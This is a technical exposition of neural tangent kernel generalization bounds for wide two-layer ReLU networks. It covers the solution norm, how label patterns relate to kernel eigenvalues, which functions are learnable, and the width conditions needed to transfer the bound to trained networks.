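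B√(2/n) = √(2rᵀK⁻¹r/n).

In a finite network, each diagonal entry is the fraction of neurons that are on for that input. With 10,000 neurons, this fraction is typically within 0.01 of 1/2, so the correction is small. The bound for a trained two-layer network has further terms because the network only approximately follows its linearisation.

Training also doesn't have to fit the data exactly. For a 1-Lipschitz loss that is zero at the correct label, the average training loss is at most ‖e‖/√n, where e is the vector of training errors. Once the squared loss ½‖e‖² has fallen to ½, this average is at most 1/√n, or about 0.03 for 1,000 examples.

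The squared loss itself needs more care because its slope is unbounded. E, Ma and Wu (2021), in *The Generalization Error of the Minimum-norm Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, handled this for random feature models, in which training changes only the output weights. Inside a ball, the outputs are bounded by some constant C in size. If the labels are at most 1 in size, the loss ½(f(x) − y)² has a slope of at most C + 1 and a value of at most (C + 1)²/2. The theorem multiplies the complexity by the slope, and both grow with the norm, so the bound on squared error grows with the square of the norm.

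### Choosing the radius after seeing the labels

The theorem requires the class F to be chosen before the data arrive, so we can't set R to B, which depends on the labels. Instead, we can apply the theorem to a grid of radii simultaneously and pick one after seeing the data.

We allow each radius i = 1, 2, 3, … a failure probability of 6τ/(π²i²). These probabilities add up to τ, so with probability at least 1 − τ the bound holds at every radius simultaneously. Once we have the data, we use the smallest whole-number radius that is at least B. Bartlett and Mendelson use this method in a proof about decision trees, although they print the weights without the square that makes the sum converge.

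The grid costs two small amounts. Rounding B up to a whole number adds less than √(2/n) to the main term. The smaller failure probability replaces ln(2/τ) in the confidence term with

ln(2/τ) + ln(π²/6) + 2 ln i,

which grows only with the logarithm of the radius. For 1,000 examples and τ = 5%, the confidence term is 0.13 for a single radius chosen in advance. On the grid it is 0.18 at radius 5 and 0.25 at radius 100.

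Arora and colleagues use a finite grid of radii. If the labels have absolute value at most 1 and the initial output is zero, B² is at most n/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K, so whole-number radii up to about √(n/λ) are enough. Each radius gets an equal share of the failure probability, which makes the confidence term of order √(ln(n/(λτ))/n).

The initial weights must satisfy the same condition as the class, since they determine both the initial function and the gradient features. A random initialisation satisfies it, and so does a network trained on separate data. But if the gradient features come from weights trained on the same n examples, then K and F depend on the labels, and using a grid of radii does not remove this dependence.

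### Scale and the number of parameters

A value of B means little without the kernel it belongs to. Suppose every weight is written as twice a new parameter. The derivatives with respect to the new parameters are twice as large, so K is four times as large, and the change needed to fit the labels is half as long. The bound depends on the product of B and √(trace K), which stays the same. In full, the main term for any kernel is

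2√(rᵀK⁻¹r × trace K)/n.

The same cancellation occurs when we multiply the output of a network by a large number s, as in lazy training, if that output starts at zero. B shrinks by a factor of s and the gradient features grow by the same factor, so the bound doesn't improve however little the weights move.

Rescaling only some of the weights changes the shape of the kernel and has the same effect as preconditioning with a matrix P. The derivation still holds with the new kernel, provided P does not depend on the training data. Preconditioned gradient descent therefore has its own bound, which can be smaller or larger than the one for ordinary gradient descent.

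The formula does not contain the number of weights p. As a ReLU network gets wider, p grows without limit, but the diagonal of K stays near 1/2 and B approaches its infinite-width value.

Bounds based on counting labellings do much worse here. If K is invertible, the linearised network can produce all 2ⁿ patterns of signs on the training inputs. In lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, a standard counting bound for such a class shows that the expected gap between test and training loss is at most √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.2, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. Limiting the length of the weight change helps because many of those patterns require a long one.

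A bound can still require a minimum width. E and colleagues state their bound in terms of the target function's norm under the infinite-width kernel, so the finite kernel matrix must be close to its limit. Their theorem assumes at least 8n² ln(2n²/τ)/λ² random features, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. For 1,000 examples, λ = 0.001 and τ = 5%, this is about 10¹⁴ features. Adding more does not change the bound. A bound that uses the finite network's own K and B does not require a minimum width.

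### How large the bound is

With 1,000 training examples and a squared norm of 20, the main term is √(40/1,000) = 0.2. The rest of the bound is of similar size. This table gives the full bound for the ReLU kernel with the same squared norm and a failure probability of 5%. B is about 4.47, so the bound uses the next grid value, 5.

| Training examples | Main term | Main term with B rounded up | Confidence term | Total bound |
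|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.183 | 0.406 |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 0.071 | 0.058 | 0.128 |
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.041 |

So a main term of 0.2 guarantees an error rate of at most about 41%, not 20%. Papers often quote only the main term because it is the part that depends on the labels and is useful for comparing datasets of the same size, but it does not bound the error rate on its own.

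The bound is vacuous once the squared norm reaches n/2, or 500 for 1,000 examples, because its main term is then at least 1. Guessing between two equally common classes already gives an error rate of 50%, and the main term reaches that level at a squared norm of n/8, or 125 for 1,000 examples.

With labels of ±1 and an initial output of zero, B² is at least n divided by the largest eigenvalue of K. That eigenvalue is at most the trace, n/2, so B² is at least 2 and the main term is at least 2/√n, or 0.063 for 1,000 examples. For purely random labels, B² averages at least 2n, because the eigenvalues of K average 1/2 and their inverses therefore average at least 2. When B² is 2n, the main term is 2. A value this large is expected, since no method can predict random labels better than chance and any valid bound must allow for an error rate of 50%.

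The squared norm in the table stays at 20 as the data grow, which is an assumption about the labels. Each new example adds a constraint, so B cannot decrease. If the labels minus the initial outputs are the values of some function with RKHS norm M, that function fits every training set and B never exceeds M. The main term is then at most M√(2/n), and halving it takes four times as much data. If B² instead grows in proportion to n, more data do not reduce the main term.

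The formula can be computed from the training data and the kernel, without training a network. Arora and colleagues contrast this with earlier norm-based bounds, which depend on the trained weights.

### An upper bound only

A small B guarantees a low test error, but the test error can also be low when B is large. Suppose that one of 1,000 training inputs has gradient features of length 0.01, perpendicular to the features of all the others, and a label of 1. If the initial output is zero, fitting this label requires the weight change to have a component of length 100 along those features. This component adds 10,000 to B² and, if the other diagonal entries of K are 1/2, raises the main term to about 4.5. But it does not change the prediction at any input whose features are perpendicular to it. If nearly all new inputs are of this kind, the test error barely changes.

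The ReLU kernel does not allow such short features for inputs of unit length, but the difference between two nearly identical inputs has a similar effect. Fitting two inputs that are one degree apart and have opposite labels requires a solution with a squared norm of at least 701. The same minimum applies to any training set that contains them, so with 1,000 examples the main term is at least 1.18.

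The theorem is this pessimistic because it covers every function in the ball and assumes nothing about the data except that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Gradient descent returns one function, which may be much better than the worst in the ball. Bartlett and colleagues argue that uniform bounds like this one face specific barriers when a model fits noisy labels exactly, and that explaining good predictions in that case requires stronger assumptions about how the data arise. A larger norm on one dataset than on another raises the bound on the error, but not necessarily the error itself, so experiments are needed to show whether the norm and the error rise together in practice.

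## Which labels can be fitted with a small norm

The solution norm B is small when the labels line up with the leading eigenvectors of the kernel matrix K. If the labels are a smooth enough function of the input, B can stay below a fixed limit for any number n of training examples. For random labels, B² grows at least in proportion to n.

### A price for each pattern of labels

The kernel matrix has n perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every training input, so we can treat it as a pattern of labels. Any label vector is a weighted sum of these patterns. The inverse K⁻¹ has the same eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1/λᵢ, so

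B² = rᵀK⁻¹r = Σᵢ (vᵢ·r)²/λᵢ.

To fit the pattern vᵢ alone, the linearised network needs the weight change Φᵀvᵢ/λᵢ, which has a squared length of 1/λᵢ. Patterns with smaller eigenvalues therefore need larger weight changes. The weight changes for different patterns are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up.

For the two inputs at 60 degrees, the pattern (1, 1)/√2 has eigenvalue 2/3, so fitting it requires a squared norm of 1.5, while (1, −1)/√2 has eigenvalue 1/3 and requires a squared norm of 3. The labels (1, 0) have a squared projection of 1/2 onto each pattern, so fitting them requires a squared norm of 1.5/2 + 3/2 = 2.25.

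Label patterns that can be fitted with a small norm give similar labels to similar inputs. The eigenvalue λᵢ = vᵢᵀKvᵢ is the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their kernel value times the product of their entries in vᵢ. This sum is large when inputs with a large kernel value have entries of the same sign. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) also describes the kernel as a measure of similarity whose leading eigenfunctions map similar points to similar values.

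In the rest of this section the initial output is zero unless stated otherwise, so r equals the label vector y.

### Expensive patterns are slow to learn

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the vector of training errors by I − ηK, and so multiplies its component along vᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ. With a step size of 0.001, a component with eigenvalue 1 takes about 1,000 steps to fall to 37% of its initial size, and one with eigenvalue 0.01 takes about 100,000.

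Arora and colleagues proved that an actual two-layer ReLU network behaves this way too. If the network is wide enough and its initial weights are small enough, the length of its error vector after t steps is, up to a small error,

√( Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢ·y)² ).

Earlier convergence proofs used only the smallest eigenvalue, so they gave the same rate for all labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had observed that networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones, and the new formula explains why.

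The connection between speed and norm is exact for the linearised network. With very small steps, each component decays as exp(−λᵢt), where t is now the step size times the number of steps. Adding up the squared error over the whole of training gives

∫ ‖e(t)‖² dt = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/(2λᵢ) = B²/2.

The squared norm is therefore twice the area under the curve of squared training error against time, so for the same inputs, labels that give a larger area have a larger norm.

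Su and Yang (2019), in *On Learning Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, showed that the smallest eigenvalue describes training on large datasets poorly. They divide the loss by n, so the eigenvalues of K/n set the speed of training. As n grows, these approach the eigenvalues of the kernel over the whole input distribution, which decay to zero. A guarantee based on the smallest one therefore weakens with more data. But if the target function is a combination of finitely many eigenfunctions, the training error falls at a rate that does not depend on n until it reaches a level of order 1/√n. A width of order n log n is enough for this result. In their experiment with 1,000 inputs and 2,000 neurons, the network learned quadratic functions more slowly than linear ones, and training slowed as the input dimension grew.

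### Random labels

Suppose each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of everything else. The product yᵢyⱼ then averages to zero for i ≠ j, so the average of (vᵢ·y)² is the squared length of vᵢ, which is 1. Random labels contain every pattern in equal measure, including the most expensive ones. Their average squared norm is the sum of all the prices:

E[B²] = Σᵢ 1/λᵢ = trace K⁻¹.

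The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit for this sum:

n² = (Σᵢ √λᵢ × 1/√λᵢ)² ≤ (Σᵢ λᵢ)(Σᵢ 1/λᵢ) = trace K × trace K⁻¹.

For the infinite-width ReLU kernel and inputs of unit length, the trace of K is n/2, so E[B²] is at least 2n. The square of the bound's main term, 2B²/n, therefore averages at least 4.

The two sides are equal only if all the eigenvalues are equal, which for this kernel means that all the training inputs are perpendicular to each other. Any spread in the eigenvalues raises E[B²]. If half are 0.99 and half are 0.01, it is about 50n.

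An average can hide many cheap cases, but a second argument shows that most random labellings are expensive. Since Φδ* = y,

n = y·y = δ*·Φᵀy ≤ B‖Φᵀy‖, and so B² ≥ n²/(yᵀKy).

The quantity yᵀKy is never negative, and its average over all labellings is trace K = n/2. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds four times this average for at most a quarter of labellings. For the rest, B² is at least n/2 and the main term is at least 1. By the same argument, the main term is below 0.5 for at most one labelling in sixteen.

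The same result holds for every other architecture. For a general kernel, the square of the main term is 4B² × trace K/n², and the same inequality shows that its average over label patterns is at least 4. A different kernel can only reduce the norm needed to fit some patterns relative to the norm needed for others.

Simon describes a similar trade-off in the predictions themselves. He measures how closely the trained function aligns with the target, which he calls learnability. For an eigenfunction with eigenvalue μ, it is approximately μ/(μ + C), where C falls towards zero as the training set grows. The learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions add up to exactly n, the number of training examples, so 1,000 examples are enough to learn 1,000 eigenfunctions fully or 2,000 by half. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) proves that the total is the same for any complete set of orthogonal functions.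 Simon found that this result also held approximately for trained networks of finite width with one or four hidden layers.

### Labels that follow a function

If the labels are the values of a function g in the kernel's RKHS, then g fits every training set, so B never exceeds the RKHS norm of g. B² is a sum over the eigenvectors of K, in which each term is the squared projection of the labels divided by the eigenvalue. Let μⱼ be the eigenvalues of the kernel over the input distribution and gⱼ the coefficients of g in its eigenfunctions. For a large training set, the leading eigenvalues of K are close to nμⱼ and the squared projections are close to ngⱼ², so each leading term is close to gⱼ²/μⱼ, the corresponding term in the squared RKHS norm of g. The sum therefore stays finite as examples add terms, and B² rises towards that squared norm.

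*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a standard scale of smoothness, on which a function has smoothness s if gⱼ = aⱼμⱼ^(s/2) and the squares of the aⱼ have a finite sum. The RKHS consists of the functions with s = 1. For rougher functions, which only reach a smaller s, the sum of gⱼ²/μⱼ diverges, and B² grows without limit as n increases.

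Class labels can easily be this rough. Every function in the RKHS of the ReLU kernel is continuous, so none can jump from −1 to 1 at a class boundary. If the two classes touch, a larger training set contains closer pairs with opposite labels, and the squared norm needed to fit such a pair grows in inverse proportion to the angle between the inputs.

### Polynomials and other smooth functions

To use the result about functions, we need to know which ones have a small RKHS norm. For the infinite-width ReLU kernel, a power series gives many of them. Write z = x·x′ for inputs of unit length. Since arccos z = π/2 − arcsin z, the kernel equals

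z/4 + (z arcsin z)/(2π) = z/4 + (1/2π)(z² + z⁴/6 + 3z⁶/40 + …).

Each power zᵖ is an inner product of two vectors, one containing every product of p entries of x and the other the same products for x′. If x has two entries, x₁ and x₂, the first vector for p = 2 is (x₁², x₁x₂, x₂x₁, x₂²). The kernel is therefore an inner product of feature vectors that contain one block of these products for each power in the series. The block for zᵖ is scaled by √cₚ, where cₚ is the coefficient of zᵖ.

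The function α(β·x)ᵖ, for a number α and a vector β, is a weighted sum of the features in block p. The weights needed have length |α|‖β‖ᵖ/√cₚ, so B is at most this large. Arora and colleagues proved the result with matrix inequalities and rounded the answer up to a simpler formula:

B ≤ 3p|α|‖β‖ᵖ, for p = 1 and every even p.

The table compares the two limits when |α| and ‖β‖ are both 1.

| Power p | Coefficient cₚ | Limit 1/√cₚ | Limit 3p |
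|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 2.00 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.159 | 2.51 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 6.14 | 12 |
| 6 | 0.012 | 9.15 | 18 |

The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so the limits extend to sums of such powers. Arora and colleagues give several examples:

- For a linear function β·x, B² is at most a constant times ‖β‖². The constant is 4 by the calculation above.
- For a quadratic function xᵀAx with a symmetric matrix A, B is at most 6 times the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of A.
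- For cos(β·x) − 1, the Taylor series of the cosine contains only even powers, and adding up its terms gives B ≤ 3‖β‖ sinh‖β‖.

In the quadratic and cosine examples, the paper gives these expressions, without their constants, as limits on B². They are limits on B and have to be squared to limit B², because doubling the labels doubles the eigenvalues of A but quadruples B².

The cosine bound grows quickly with frequency, from B² ≤ 12.4 at ‖β‖ = 1 to about 1.2 million at ‖β‖ = 5. Much of its size comes from adding lengths across blocks of features. These blocks are perpendicular, so we can add squared lengths instead, which lowers the bounds to about 1.6 and 81,000.

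Arora and colleagues also include a less smooth function, (β·x) arctan(β·x/2) with ‖β‖ at most 1. Their formula bounds its norm below 4. An earlier theorem by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang requires the Taylor coefficients to shrink faster, so it does not cover this function.

None of these limits depends on n, but they do depend on the number of input entries, d, once the typical size of the labels is fixed. For inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere, β·x has a typical size of ‖β‖/√d. Labels of typical size 1 therefore need ‖β‖ = √d, and the limit on B² becomes 4d. With d = 100 this is 400, so the main term is guaranteed to be below 1 only with more than 800 examples. A quadratic function of typical size 1 that averages to zero has a squared RKHS norm of about πd², or 32,000, and would need about 64,000 examples. Real images are far from evenly spread, and the simplest patterns in them can be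 fitted with a much smaller norm.

### The missing odd powers

The power series contains no z³, z⁵ or higher odd power. The reason is a symmetry of the ReLU network without biases. In the linearised network, neuron r contributes a multiple of δᵣ·x if it is on and nothing if it is off, where δᵣ is the change in its weights. Apart from inputs exactly at the kink, the neuron is on for exactly one of x and −x. If g is the function that training adds, then

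g(x) − g(−x) = (1/√m) Σᵣ aᵣ δᵣ·x,

whichever neurons are on. The right-hand side is linear in x. So g is always a linear function plus an even function, meaning one with equal values at x and −x. The original network has the same limitation, because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. More neurons or more training cannot remove it.

Ju, Lin and Shroff (2021), in *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models*, turned this into results about test error for inputs spread evenly over the sphere. Their learnable functions are weighted mixtures of kernel functions centred at points z on the sphere:

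f(x) = ∫ k(x, z) h(z) dz,

where k is the infinite-width ReLU kernel, dz is the uniform distribution over the sphere and the average of |h| is finite. The weights h may include point masses. Since the kernel never exceeds 1/2, the RKHS norm of f is at most the average of |h| divided by √2. The norm bound therefore covers all these functions already.

The 2021 paper also accounts for width. If h is bounded and the labels contain no noise, the test error of the minimum-norm solution approaches a limit close to 1/√n as the network widens, and the gap to that limit shrinks at a rate close to one over the square root of the width. In linear regression with Gaussian features, by contrast, the error rises back to that of always predicting zero as p grows. The theorem requires a width of order at least n²⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾, which is more than 10⁵⁴ neurons for 1,000 examples and d = 10.

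The paper also proves a lower bound on the error for functions outside the class. As the width grows, the minimum-norm solution approaches a function inside the class, whatever the training data. If the target is a positive distance from every such function, the root-mean-square error cannot fall below that distance, however large n is. The theorem of Arora and colleagues gives only upper bounds.

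Ju and colleagues tested both cases with 50 training points on a circle, where the target is a function of the angle. When the target combined the frequencies 0, 1, 2 and 4, the test error fell to a low level as the network widened. For a target combining the frequencies 3, 5, 7 and 9, the linearised network always had a higher error than predicting zero. Actual networks trained by gradient descent followed the same trends.

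The result is worse than predicting zero because the learned function is the sum of a linear part and an even part, and the target is orthogonal to both. The mean squared error is therefore the mean square of the target, which is the error from predicting zero, plus the mean square of the learned function.

On the sphere, the cubic (β·x)³ has a linear part, equal to 3/(d+2) times β·x when ‖β‖ = 1. The network can learn this part but not the remainder. The linear part accounts for 90% of the cubic's mean square when d = 2, and its share approaches 60% as d grows. The paper's claim that a power such as (β·x)³ is as far from the class as it is from zero is therefore too strong.

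### Biases and a third layer

Giving each neuron a trainable bias is equivalent to adding a constant entry to every input. The extended input (x, 1) has the mirror image (−x, −1), which never occurs as an input, so the symmetry no longer restricts the function of x. The kernel now depends on a combination of z = x·x′ and a constant. Even powers of this combination, such as (z + 1)⁴, contain odd powers of z when expanded. Su and Yang showed that for one such kernel, with unit inputs and a constant entry of 1, polynomials of every degree have positive eigenvalues.

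The size of the constant entry affects the norm needed to fit a label. Ju, Lin and Shroff, in *On the Generalization Power of the Overfitted Three-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Model* (2022), compare a "normal" bias, which is about as large as one typical entry of x, with a "balanced" bias, which is as large as the whole vector. With normal bias, the kernel approaches the one without bias as d grows, and the coefficient of z³ shrinks like 1/d. For d = 100 and ‖β‖ = 1, the power series bounds the squared norm of (β·x)³ by about 980 with normal bias and 78 with balanced bias.

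A third layer can replace the bias. The 2022 paper studies ReLU networks with two hidden layers in which training changes only the weights between them. Without bias, the learnable functions of this network include all polynomials. This class is strictly larger than that of two-layer networks without bias and at least as large as that of two-layer networks with bias. The symmetry argument fails because the outputs of the first hidden layer are never negative, so x and −x do not give opposite inputs to the second. In the kernel formula, the first layer contributes a constant term that acts as a bias.

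The paper's error bound again has a term of order 1/√n for labels without noise. For fixed n, the effect of finite width shrinks like 1/√m₂ with the width m₂ of the second hidden layer, but only like (log m₁/m₁)^(1/4) with the width m₁ of the first. At a given total number of neurons, the bound therefore favours a wide second layer. In simulations with 200 examples, widening the second layer also reduced the error more than widening the first.

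Ju and colleagues compared the kernels on the target (d+2)/3 × (β·x)³ − β·x, where ‖β‖ = 1. This is a cubic without its linear part, so a two-layer network without bias cannot learn any of it. For infinitely wide networks and d = 2, every other version learned it about equally well. At d = 15, the two-layer network with normal bias did almost as badly as the one without bias, while the balanced version and all the three-layer versions still did well. A function that is learnable in principle can therefore still need too large a norm to be learned from the available data.

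### Labels of real images

Arora and colleagues tested these ideas on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images from each dataset. They scaled every image to unit length and used labels of ±1. They trained two-layer networks with 10,000 neurons and small initial weights on the full training set, using a step size of 0.001.

The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix decayed quickly. The true labels had large projections on the leading eigenvectors, while the projections of random labels were close to uniform, as expected from the calculation for random signs. Training was faster with the true labels than with random ones, and it was extremely slow with a third set of labels, proportional to the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Results on CIFAR were similar to those on MNIST.

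In a second experiment, they replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones and compared the test error with the main term √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n). Both rose with the share of random labels, and the main term almost matched the trend of the error.

The match is weaker evidence than it may seem. Arora and colleagues randomised the test labels as well as the training labels. If a share s of the test labels is random, even a perfect classifier gets about s/2 of them wrong, so the test error must rise with s regardless of the norm. The levels also cannot match, because with fully random labels the test error is about 50%, while the square of the main term averages at least 4. All the comparisons within a dataset use the same images and therefore the same kernel, so they do not test whether the norm can rank different datasets or architectures.

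Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, measured how quickly the projections of true labels onto the kernel's eigenvectors shrink as the eigenvalues decrease. They trained a five-layer convolutional network and a five-layer fully connected network on all of CIFAR-10 and computed empirical kernels for batches of 100 images. Apart from the first few eigenvectors, (vᵢ·y)² was roughly proportional to λᵢ² throughout training. Each term (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ of the squared norm is then roughly proportional to λᵢ, so the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues, which need the most norm per unit of projection, add almost nothing to B².

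Their explanation is that similar images tend to have similar labels. Take two inputs separated by a small angle, with labels that differ by at most a constant times that angle. The difference between the two labels is the pattern that needs the largest norm to fit, relative to its size. Its squared projection is of the order of the angle squared, and its eigenvalue is of the order of the angle, so the squared projection scales as the eigenvalue squared. Marreddy and Liu proved this for two inputs and infinitely wide networks of any depth. For classification, the argument requires a gap between the classes, since labels of ±1 cannot change gradually.

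The errors that training has to remove fall off more slowly. Marreddy and Liu found that the squared projections of outputs minus labels were proportional to λᵢ, not λᵢ². If this holds at initialisation, where these errors equal −r, every eigenvector beyond the first few contributes about equally to rᵀK⁻¹r. The squared norm would then grow in proportion to n, and more data would not reduce the main term, even though the labels alone have a small norm. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result that the random initial function is too rough to have a finite RKHS norm. The measurements used batches of 100 images, so they do not directly show how the norm grows over a full training set, but they give another reason to initialise the network with zero output.

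## Transferring the bound to trained two-layer networks

So far, the bound applies only to the linearised network. A real ReLU network departs from its linearisation whenever a neuron switches on or off for one of the inputs. Arora and colleagues proved that if a two-layer network is wide enough, few neurons switch, and the same main term bounds the test error of the trained network. Their proof requires a width far greater than that of any network in use.

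The network is the two-layer ReLU network from the first section, with inputs of length 1 and labels of size at most 1. Its inner weights start as independent Gaussians with standard deviation κ, which is at most 1. This κ is unrelated to the criterion for lazy training in the first section. K is the infinite-width kernel matrix, λ₀ is its smallest eigenvalue and τ is again the failure probability.

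### How far one neuron moves

A gradient descent step changes wᵣ by η/√m times a sum of the training inputs that activate the neuron, each multiplied by its error. Since each input has length 1, the change has length at most η/√m times the sum of the absolute errors, and so at most η√n‖e‖/√m.

In 2018 Du, Zhai and colleagues proved that in a wide enough network the squared loss shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − ηλ₀/2 at every step. The steps of each neuron therefore shrink geometrically, and adding them up shows that no neuron ever moves further than

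4√n ‖e(0)‖ / (√m λ₀).

The initial error vector e(0) has length of order √(n/τ) or less, with probability at least 1 − τ. This gives the first half of Lemma 5.3 in the 2019 paper: each neuron stays within a distance

R = O( n / (√m λ₀ √τ) )

of its starting point. (R was the radius of the whole ball in the earlier section on the bound. From here on it is the limit for a single neuron.)

### Why few neurons switch

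As in the earlier count for bias-only training, a neuron that moves by at most R can switch for xᵢ only if wᵣ·xᵢ began within R of zero. With an initial scale of κ, this has probability at most about 0.8R/κ, so on average at most about 0.8mR/κ of the m neurons can switch for a given input. This number again grows only as √m.

Each entry of the kernel matrix is x·x′ times the fraction of neurons that are on for both inputs, so its expected change is at most about 1.6R/κ. Arora and colleagues add up all n² entries and find that the whole matrix changes by at most order

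n³ / (√m λ₀ κ τ^(3/2)).

This must be small compared with λ₀, or the kernel matrix could become singular and training could stall. Solving for the width gives m of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴κ²τ³), as the 2018 theorem requires.

The argument uses induction over the training steps to avoid circularity, because the neurons stay close to their initial values only if the errors shrink, which in turn requires the neurons to stay close. If the errors have shrunk at the claimed rate up to some step, every neuron is still within R of its initial value, so the kernel matrix is still close to its initial value and the next step shrinks the errors as well.

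The sixth power of n comes partly from a loose estimate. The norm of an n-by-n matrix is at most n times its largest entry, so a bound that holds for every entry at once removes a factor of n from the drift bound. The required width then falls to order n⁴/(λ₀⁴κ²), ignoring logarithms and factors of τ.

### How far the whole network moves

If each of the m neurons moves by at most R, their total movement is at most √m R. But this bound is of order n/λ₀ and does not depend on the labels. With 1,000 examples and λ₀ = 1/2 (the largest possible value of λ₀), it is about 2,000, ignoring constants. The norm √(yᵀK⁻¹y) is at most 45 in that case, and much smaller for simple labels.

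The proof therefore couples the real weights to the auxiliary linear path, whose total movement is √(yᵀK⁻¹y) up to the small difference between the finite and infinite-width kernels. The real network changes its weights by −ηΦ(t)ᵀe(t) at step t, where Φ(t) holds the derivatives at the current weights. Replacing Φ(t) with its initial value and e(t) with the linear model's errors, −(I − ηK)ᵗy, turns one path into the other. Arora and colleagues bound the cost of both replacements, summed over all steps. The result is the second half of Lemma 5.3: at every step, the total weight change is at most

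√(yᵀK⁻¹y) + O( nκ/(λ₀τ) ) + poly(n, 1/λ₀, 1/τ) / (m^(1/4) κ^(1/2)).

The middle term arises because training has to cancel the initial outputs, which are of order κ. The last term is the effect of finite width, and it falls slowly, as m^(−1/4), because of how switches change the gradient features. When a neuron switches for xᵢ, a block of length 1/√m appears in or disappears from φ(xᵢ). If a fraction s of the neurons switch, the squared length of the change is s, so its length is √s. Since s falls as 1/√m, the length falls as m^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many neurons.

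### The complexity of networks near initialisation

Now take all networks in which no neuron has moved further than R and the total weight change is at most D. Lemma 5.4 bounds the Rademacher complexity of this class by

(D/√(2n)) × (1 + (2 ln(2/τ)/m)^(1/4)) + 2R²√m/κ + R√(2 ln(2/τ)).

D/√(2n) is the complexity of the linear model. The factor after it is needed because, in a finite network, the fraction of neurons that are on for an input is not exactly 1/2.

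The other two terms bound how far the network's outputs can be from those of its linearisation. For one input, about 0.8mR/κ neurons can switch, and each adds at most 2R/√m to the difference. Their product is 1.6R²√m/κ, which the lemma rounds up to 2R²√m/κ. The last term accounts for random variation in the number of neurons that start near zero.

For a fixed R, the term 2R²√m/κ would grow with the width. But the limit on single neurons shrinks with the width. Writing R = Cn/(√m λ₀ √τ) for a constant C gives

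2R²√m/κ = 2C²n² / (√m λ₀² τ κ),

which goes to zero as m grows. It falls below 1/√n once m is of order n⁵/(λ₀⁴κ²τ²). This is why the proof needs both limits. The total movement alone would allow a few neurons to move a long way, and the linear approximation could fail for them.

The class must not depend on the labels. R depends only on n, m, λ₀ and τ, so it meets this requirement. D does depend on the labels, but Lemma 5.4 holds for every D at once, and we handle this dependence with the grid of radii from the linear case.

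### The full theorem

Theorem 5.1 combines these results. It has the following conditions:

- The n training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and with probability at least 1 − τ/3 the smallest eigenvalue of K is at least λ₀ > 0.
- The initial scale κ is O(λ₀τ/n).
- The width m is at least κ⁻² times a polynomial in n, 1/λ₀ and 1/τ.
- Gradient descent has a step size η of O(λ₀/n²) and runs for at least order ln(n/τ)/(ηλ₀) steps.
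- The loss lies between 0 and 1, is 1-Lipschitz in the output and is zero at the correct label.

Then, with probability at least 1 − τ over the initial weights and the training set,

test loss ≤ √(2yᵀK⁻¹y/n) + O( √(ln(n/(λ₀τ))/n) ).

The failure probability has three equal parts: one for a training set with too small an eigenvalue, one for an unlucky initialisation and one for an unrepresentative training set. For labels of ±1, using the ramp loss shows that the same expression bounds the misclassification rate.

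The second term includes sizeable constants. The proof allows 1/√n for the remaining training loss and 4/√n for rounding D up to the grid and for all the errors of the linear approximation. For the earlier example of 1,000 examples and a squared norm of 20, these allowances add 0.16 to the main term of 0.2. The confidence term adds another 0.2 in the best case of λ₀ = 1/2, so the bound is about 0.55, compared with 0.41 for the linear model. Guessing between two equally common classes has an expected error of 0.5, which is below this bound. A wider network, a smaller κ and longer training would bring the bound closer to 0.41.

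### Why the initial scale must be small but not zero

The condition on κ keeps the term nκ/(λ₀τ) at order one, so the initial outputs add at most order 1/√n to the bound. But smaller initial weights require a wider network, and halving κ quadruples the required width.

The method fails at κ = 0. Every neuron starts at the kink, and all neurons with the same outer weight receive the same gradient at every step. They remain identical, so the network behaves like one with two neurons, however large m is.

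For a given width m, the two error terms in the movement bound are smallest when κ is proportional to m^(−1/6). They then shrink at the same rate, so halving them requires 64 times as many neurons.

The condition on κ is stricter than necessary, at least for the linear model. There the initial outputs lengthen the solution by at most their own length divided by √λ₀, which is about κ√(n/(2λ₀)), so it is enough for κ to be of order √(λ₀/n). Pairing neurons so that their initial outputs cancel, as described earlier, removes this extra length for any κ. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023) initialise their networks this way in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on R*.

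They also connect the linear model to the network more directly, by proving that as the width grows, the trained network's test error approaches that of the kernel predictor at all training times simultaneously. This result transfers every property of the kernel predictor, including its failures, whereas a complexity bound transfers only an upper limit. The theorem requires a "sufficiently large" width but does not specify how large.

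### What the smallest eigenvalue does

λ₀ hardly affects the bound itself, where it appears only inside a logarithm. Its role is in the conditions. It sets the guaranteed speed of training, and therefore how long each neuron keeps moving, and it also sets how much the kernel matrix can change before training might stall. Both effects enter the width, which is why the requirement contains λ₀⁴ and not a lower power.

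A single pair of similar inputs makes λ₀ small. If two training inputs are one degree apart, the smaller eigenvalue of their 2-by-2 kernel matrix is about 0.003. Since λ₀ cannot be larger than this, 1/λ₀⁴ is at least 1.5 × 10¹⁰. Lai and colleagues found a similar dependence for points on a line and a network with biases, where the smallest eigenvalue is proportional to the smallest gap between two points. For n equally spaced points, that eigenvalue is of order 1/n, so n⁶/λ₀⁴ would grow as n¹⁰.

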